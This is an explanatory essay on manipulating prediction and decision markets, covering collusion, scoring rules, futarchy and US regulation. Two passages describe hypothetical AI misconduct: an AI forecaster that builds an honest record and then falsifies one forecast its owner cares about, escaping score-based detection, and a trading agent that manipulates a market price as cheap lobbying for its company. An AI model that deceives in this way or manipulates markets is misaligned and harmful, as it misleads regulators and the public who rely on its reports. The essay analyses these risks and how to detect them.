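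People need to trust one another to coordinate their reports this way, but a program that controls both accounts can do it automatically. The mean forecast is still 0.60, but the median can change, and the organiser can no longer tell which account was the better forecaster. Under a logarithmic score, the accounts can guarantee themselves a gain by both reporting 0.62, which changes the mean too. Scoring entrants relative to one another, as Metaculus does, helps only a little, because two accounts in a field of ten still keep eight ninths of the gain.

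Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Waggoner study how to stop forecasters from colluding to gain whatever the outcome in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020). In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden prove that payment rules can prevent this and still give each forecaster an incentive to report honestly. Under their rules, a group's total payment depends only on its average forecast, and changing that average lowers the total in at least one outcome.

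A simple rule for two accounts has both properties. The organiser pays each account the other's squared error minus its own. He then adds the other account's forecast to that payment if the event doesn't happen, and subtracts it if the event does. An account can affect its own payment only through its own squared error, so it should report honestly. The squared errors cancel when the two payments are added, so the total is the sum of the forecasts if the event doesn't happen, and minus that sum if it does. Replacing 0.40 and 0.80 with two reports of 0.60 therefore gains nothing, because both pairs sum to 1.20.

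This rule removes the riskless gain, but an owner of two accounts can still gain on average by taking a risk and misreporting from both. Suppose the owner thinks the chance is 60%. Honest reports of 0.60 give an expected total of 1.2 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.6, or −0.24, while reporting 0 from both accounts gives 0. The rule also makes each entrant's payment depend on other people's forecasts, which entrants may find hard to understand or accept. When the organiser can identify an owner's accounts, it is simpler to pay for one forecast from all of them together.

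### An honest record and one false forecast

An AI system could forecast honestly on hundreds of questions and distort only the one its owner cares about. Suppose it answers 300 questions and, on one of them, reports a probability of 0.60 when it believes 0.30. This adds 0.09 to its expected squared error on that question, or 0.0003 to its average across all 300. If squared errors typically vary by 0.2 from question to question, luck moves the average by about 0.012, roughly 40 times as much. By the system's own estimate, there is also a 30% chance that the event happens and the false forecast improves its score.

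The system's record of honest forecasts makes the distortion more effective. If the system has earned a quarter of the weight in the combined forecast, its distorted forecast moves the result by 7.5 points. Using the median instead limits the damage, since one entrant can move it only as far as a neighbouring forecast. But if entrants can see one another's forecasts, others may follow the system with the best record.

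Scoring can detect a repeated distortion. If the system reports 0.60 on 20 independent questions about one company when it believes 0.30, its reports imply that about 12 of the events will happen, but only about six will. If the 0.60 forecasts were honest and well calibrated, six or fewer events would happen about 0.6% of the time. The organiser should decide in advance which groups of questions to check, because a search through hundreds of possible groups will turn up suspicious patterns by chance.

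No score can reliably expose a lie on a single question. The organiser can make the lie more expensive by paying more for accuracy on that question. But if the owner would gain $1 million from the lie, the payment would have to fall by more than $11 million for each point of squared error to offset that gain, because the lie adds only 0.09 points. Everyone could also see from an unusually large payment which question matters.

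Organisers can test an AI system more easily than a person because they can run it again. They can ask a fresh copy the same question in different words, remove any sign of who wants the answer, and ask separately for the chance that the event won't happen. If the forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.60 only when the prompt mentions a pending decision, they have a strong reason to exclude the system. These tests require a fixed version that the organisers control and a record of the news it searched, but many companies won't hand over their best system. Even in a controlled test, a system may recognise an important question from its subject. Organisers can also compare its forecast with those of unrelated forecasters and ask for the evidence behind any large gap, since an honest forecaster with new information will also disagree with the others.

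## Markets whose prices guide public decisions

An official who acts on a market price gives other people a reason to change it. The Romney buyer on Intrade could hope for little more than better morale and donations. If a regulator consults a price before imposing a rule, the companies covered by the rule stand to save whatever it would cost them. A trader who pays for his contracts in full can't lose more than he paid, but the decision may be worth to him many times that amount.

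### What it costs to influence a ruling

Suppose a regulator is considering a safety rule for an industry. She checks the price of a contract that pays $1 if the industry goes two years without a serious accident, and she is less likely to impose the rule if the price is high. The evidence supports a price of 0.40. A company that would lose $10 million under the rule buys 500,000 contracts for $250,000, which raises the price to 0.60. These figures correspond to an LMSR market with a liquidity parameter b of about 617,000.

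The contracts are worth 40 cents each on average, or $200,000 in total, so the company expects to lose $50,000. If the higher price raises the chance of a favourable ruling by 10 percentage points, that increase is worth $1 million to the company, 20 times the expected loss.

Consistent with the self-correction argument, other traders can expect to make $50,000 by pushing the price back down. But the company can raise it again, and it would have to push the price up 20 times in total before its expected losses matched the value of that chance. The company also needs the price to be wrong only when the regulator looks at it.

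A deeper market makes each push more expensive:

| Market depth | Expected loss per push | Expected net gain from one push | Operator's maximum subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0.43 million |
| 10 times as deep | $500,000 | $500,000 | $4.3 million |
| 20 times as deep | $1 million | 0 | $8.5 million |
| 40 times as deep | $2 million | −$1 million | $17 million |

Depth gives much less protection if the regulator uses a fixed threshold. Suppose she always drops the rule when the price is above 0.50, and the evidence supports 0.49. Raising the price to 0.51 costs the company about $500 on average in the original market, and less than $10,000 in one 20 times as deep. The public may lose little when the evidence is so evenly balanced, but the company still saves the full $10 million. A regulator can avoid this by treating prices of 0.49 and 0.51 as equivalent and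 deciding such cases on other evidence.

### Decision markets and futarchy

A decision market helps someone choose between options by pricing the outcome under each one. Suppose a city wants fewer road accidents and is considering two designs, A and B. One contract pays $1 if accidents fall after the city builds A, and another pays $1 if they fall after it builds B. If the city builds A, the exchange cancels every trade in the contract on B and returns the money. The simplest policy is to build whichever design has the higher price, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls the MAX rule.

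Hanson suggested in 1999 that prediction markets could estimate the effects of policies, such as how laws on carrying concealed guns would change the murder rate. A year later he proposed futarchy, a system of government with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected officials would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law if markets predicted higher welfare with it than without it. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that people can't separate values from beliefs so easily, and says he would bet against futarchy.

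Cancelling trades on the rejected option creates a problem, because nobody learns whether its price was right. Suppose A trades at 0.75, which is correct, and B trades at 0.40, but one trader knows that B should be at 0.60. If she only corrects B's price, the city still builds A and the exchange cancels her trades, so she earns nothing. If she also sells A until its price falls to 0.55, the city builds B. The exchange then cancels her sales of A, and with b = 100 her purchases of B earn about $8 on average. The city ends up with a 60% chance of success instead of 75%, even though she had no stake in the decision outside the market.

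*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* says such trades cost nothing after the event. A contractor who wants to build B would also do better selling A than buying B. If he overpays for B and the city builds it, he loses money, but if he sells A too cheaply, he loses money only if the city builds A anyway.

The trick works best for whoever trades last. If another trader sees A's price at 0.55 before the market closes, he can expect to make about $9 by raising it back to 0.75, because the city will then build A and his trades will count. Fast AI traders would correct such prices sooner, but they would also compete to place the final order. Closing the market at a random time would make it harder to be sure of trading last.

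According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem arises with every scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes symmetrically. With such a rule, a decision-maker who relies on an agent's predictions can't always identify and take the action she prefers.

### Why some choices must be random

Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Victor Shnayder showed that incentives are strictly proper only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. The exchange then divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability the decision-maker had given to the chosen option, to make up for the times when it cancels the trader's trades.

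Suppose the city builds the design with the higher price 95% of the time and the other design 5% of the time. When it builds the lower-priced design, traders' gains and losses are multiplied by 20. In the earlier example, the trader can now expect to make about $8 by correcting B's price and leaving A's alone. If she also pushes A's price down to 0.55, she can expect to lose about $9 on A, which is more than she gains on B.

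The lottery lowers the city's chance of success by less than one percentage point in this example. The city could make this effect smaller by building the less favoured design only 0.1% of the time, but gains and losses in those cases would be multiplied by 1,000. The operator's maximum loss on one contract would rise from about $69 to about $69,000, and traders would need much larger deposits. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies this trade-off as a major weakness of the method.

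Traders don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must believe that the city could choose any option. An elected official may find that hard to promise, since she would sometimes have to tell voters that a lottery had picked the more dangerous road.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking a single expert for a recommendation, which doesn't require a lottery. If the city pays her $1,000 when accidents fall, she does best by recommending the design most likely to reduce them. But the city relies on one person's knowledge, and $1,000 won't keep her honest if she owns shares in a contractor.

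*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that offset an adviser's interest in the decision. This can work if the city knows her stake, but it could be very expensive. An adviser who would gain $10 million from B would be indifferent between the designs only if the city paid her $10 million when it chose A or charged her $10 million when it chose B. When several advisers have competing interests, no payment scheme can guarantee the decision the city would have made from their honest reports.

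Another approach, developed with AI predictors in mind, is to score several predictors against one another so that their payments always add up to zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* finds that this competition removes a predictor's incentive to steer the decision. The result depends on the predictors having different owners, because someone who controlled all of them would receive zero in total whatever they reported and so would lose no money by lying.

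### Do conditional prices show cause and effect?

Even if every trader is honest, the prices in a decision market may reflect correlation instead of cause. Suppose a health ministry closes schools only when its private data show a severe epidemic. Severe and mild seasons are equally likely, and closing schools makes it more likely in both that hospitals will cope:

| Season | Chance hospitals cope if schools close | Chance if schools stay open |
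|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 30% |
| Mild | 90% | 85% |

Traders don't have the ministry's data, but they know it closes schools only in severe seasons. They therefore price the contract on closing schools at 0.40 and the one on keeping them open at 0.85, which makes closing look 45 points worse. If the choice revealed nothing about the season, the prices would be 0.65 for closing and 0.575 for staying open, and closing would look better.

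Hanson replies that this distortion arises only when decision-makers act on information that traders lack. He suggests letting insiders trade so that prices include what they know, announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand, and making a small share of decisions at random. Contracts that count only when a lottery decides would measure the effect of the decision directly. But if the lottery decides 5% of cases, the exchange cancels 95% of the trades, and few people will do expensive research for such a market.

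Letting insiders trade could also drive other traders away. The distortion remains even when officials treat the price as just one piece of evidence, because they also act on things traders don't know.

### What governments and online organisations have tried

The Policy Analysis Market, the best-known attempt to run a public market to inform policymakers, never opened. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing it in 2001 for about 10,000 users, who would have traded contracts on politics in the Middle East. A small part of the sample screens on the project's website listed possible events such as the assassination of Yasser Arafat. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on atrocities, and the Pentagon cancelled it within a day.

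Nobody traded, so the project provides no evidence on whether its prices would have resisted manipulation. Critics worried about a more serious form of settlement manipulation, in which someone bets on an attack and then carries it out for profit.

Governments have since mostly used forecasting systems that restrict who can take part or don't involve traders' own money. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade from 2010, and IARPA funded large forecasting tournaments and the DAGGRE market. The British government launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. When participants are identified employees, outsiders can't easily buy influence, but a department may still want a favourable forecast for its own project.

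Officials can also consult prices on commercial markets such as Kalshi. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of event contracts, cites work on Kalshi by Federal Reserve economists. They found that its prices may reflect the range of plausible economic outcomes better than surveys or traditional financial instruments. Their work supports using the prices as information, but it doesn't test what would happen if people could profit by changing a central bank's decisions.

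Some blockchain organisations go further and let market prices determine their decisions. MetaDAO, which began doing this in late 2023, opens two markets in its own token for each proposal. Trades in the first market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over several days is sufficiently higher in the first market.

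In early 2024, a trader reportedly tried to force through a proposal to sell him $50,000 of tokens. He failed because buying enough tokens to move the price would have cost more than he stood to gain. Defenders of these markets would expect this, but the possible gain was small. The road example also suggests a cheaper method, selling tokens in the market that counts only if the proposal fails. If the attack succeeds, the proposal passes and those sales don't count.

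The clearest example of forecasting for officials on AI policy is Foretell, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology launched in 2020. It asked volunteers for forecasts about technology and national security, and later became INFER, which moved to the research organisation RAND. Its forecasts gave policy staff evidence to consider but didn't determine any rule.

Many other AI policy questions appear on sites such as Manifold and Metaculus, where markets can be as thin as the ones that Rasooly and Rozzi moved for about $2. A company with millions of dollars at stake could easily afford to move such a price, although an obscure price may not influence policymakers.

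### An AI developer with a stake in the rules

Suppose the regulator in the first example is deciding whether AI developers need a licence, and the company is one of them. The company knows more than other traders about its own accidents and may be able to delay reporting one until after the contract settles. Other traders can't reliably tell whether its trades reflect its evidence or its interests, as with Alice and her hidden stake in the flu market.

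An outside stake doesn't always lead to manipulation. On a contract that pays if a licensing law passes, a developer that wants insurance buys Yes, because the contract pays when the law costs it money. A developer that wants the law to look unlikely to pass sells Yes. Publicly disclosing a developer's trades would therefore help others work out its motive, though a developer might also sell because it thinks the price is too high.

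The developer could also move the price without trading, if other traders use its model. If traders with 70% of the money rely on a model that underestimates the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points, the contract's price will be about 3.5 points too high. The error may be unintentional, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

An AI agent told to maximise its trading profit has no reason to accept an expected loss of $50,000. But an agent told to protect the company's interests might conclude that moving the price is the cheapest form of lobbying. The company's managers could then truthfully say that they never told it to manipulate a market.

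### How well would safeguards work?

A public subsidy makes the market deeper and pays people to research the question. With LMSR, the operator pays traders for improving the price, so a thousand AI traders with the same forecast can't each collect the full reward. But in the first example, the operator had to commit a subsidy of up to $8.5 million to protect a ruling worth $10 million to one company. A subsidy also does little against false reports that mislead AI traders.

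Position limits force a manipulator to spread purchases across accounts. If each account can spend $5,000, the company in the example needs 50 accounts to make its $250,000 purchase. Other traders also need $250,000 to reverse it, so the limit helps only if at least 50 well-informed people are ready to trade. AI agents make it easy to run 50 accounts, so position limits depend on checking who owns each account.

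Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, propose limiting how far the price can move at one time. They consider a manipulator who doesn't care about trading losses, roughly like a company with $10 million at stake. With a limit of 2 points per trade, the company would need ten trades to raise the price from 0.40 to 0.60. A program can place ten orders almost at once, so the exchange must also give other traders time to respond between them.

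Averaging works well when other traders correct prices quickly. If the regulator uses a seven-day average and traders undo each push within an hour, a single 20-point push raises the average by only 0.12 points. Keeping the price at 0.60 all week would take 168 pushes, with an expected loss of $8.4 million. But in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, traders had undone only a quarter of a push after a week. At that rate, one 20-point push at the start of the week would raise the average by at least 15 points.

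AI traders would make averaging more effective if they did their own research, but not if they treated the price as evidence. Averaging also gives too little weight to late news. If an accident on the final morning changes the right price, the seven-day average will hardly reflect the change.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to use many accounts, but they don't show what a trader gains from a decision. A lobbying firm could trade under its own name for an undisclosed client. For contracts that officials consult, traders therefore need to disclose who funds them and what stake they and their funders have in the decision, as well as verify their identity.

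An exchange could also ask owners which AI model each agent uses, so that officials know what percentage of the money depends on a single model. Publishing the model's name would tell a manipulator which model to mislead, so it may be safer to publish only the percentage. Owners can give false answers or change models, and even an accurate list wouldn't remove the errors that models from different companies share.

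If officials treat prices only as advice, a false price is less likely to change their decision. But the push in the first example costs $50,000 and could gain $10 million, so it remains profitable on average if it changes the ruling more than once in 200 attempts. Officials may also overreact to the risk. In the experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who merely suspected manipulation often ignored accurate prices.

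Advice is most useful when officials can check it against other forecasts. If the market gives 0.60 and a separate panel gives 0.40, an official can ask both groups for their evidence before deciding. She learns much less from the comparison if the panel's AI forecasters copied the market price.

### Rules in the United States

Event contracts on registered US exchanges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, as Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. The law bans price manipulation, including failed attempts. It also bans spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Exchanges must avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate and must monitor trading for abuse.

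The law doesn't ban trading by people who have a stake outside the market, and such a ban would also prevent people from insuring against bad outcomes. To prove traditional manipulation, the government must show that the trader intended to create an artificial price. A newer rule against fraud also covers reckless conduct. A company that openly buys contracts at a bad price may be harder to prosecute than one that places fake orders, because it can say that it was hedging or honestly expected to win.

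Exchanges and the CFTC have far more contracts to assess than they used to. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict and Those Who Do* reports that exchanges listed about five contracts a year on average from 2006 to 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

Under its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC would decide whether certain contracts are against the public interest by considering whether their prices provide useful information, whether the contracts threaten the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can administer them properly. The review covers contracts involving activities such as illegal acts, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. It would therefore probably not cover an ordinary contract on whether Congress will regulate AI, even if a company had a great deal to gain from moving the price.

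The CFTC has separately warned exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing these contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. The warning covers manipulation by people who can control an outcome, such as a teleprompter operator, but not by people who want to move a price to influence a decision.

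A rule the CFTC approved in November 2026 will give regulators better evidence about who is trading. It creates a separate reporting system for certain event contracts that traders pay for in full (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should help investigators connect accounts with the same owner, although it won't by itself show why the owner is trading.

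In 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, a proposal for much stricter controls on automated trading that would have required some algorithmic traders to register. It replaced the proposal with general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. These principles clearly cover a program that crashes the market, but one that steadily buys contracts to support a false price might not cause a disruption.

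In September 2026, the CFTC announced a public forum on AI and agentic finance for 28 October. One session was to examine whether and how existing rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people, but the agenda proposed no new rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Intent is likely to be a difficult issue if an agent decides for itself to move a price. Prosecutors may have to show what its owner knew, what he told it to do and whether he ignored an obvious risk.
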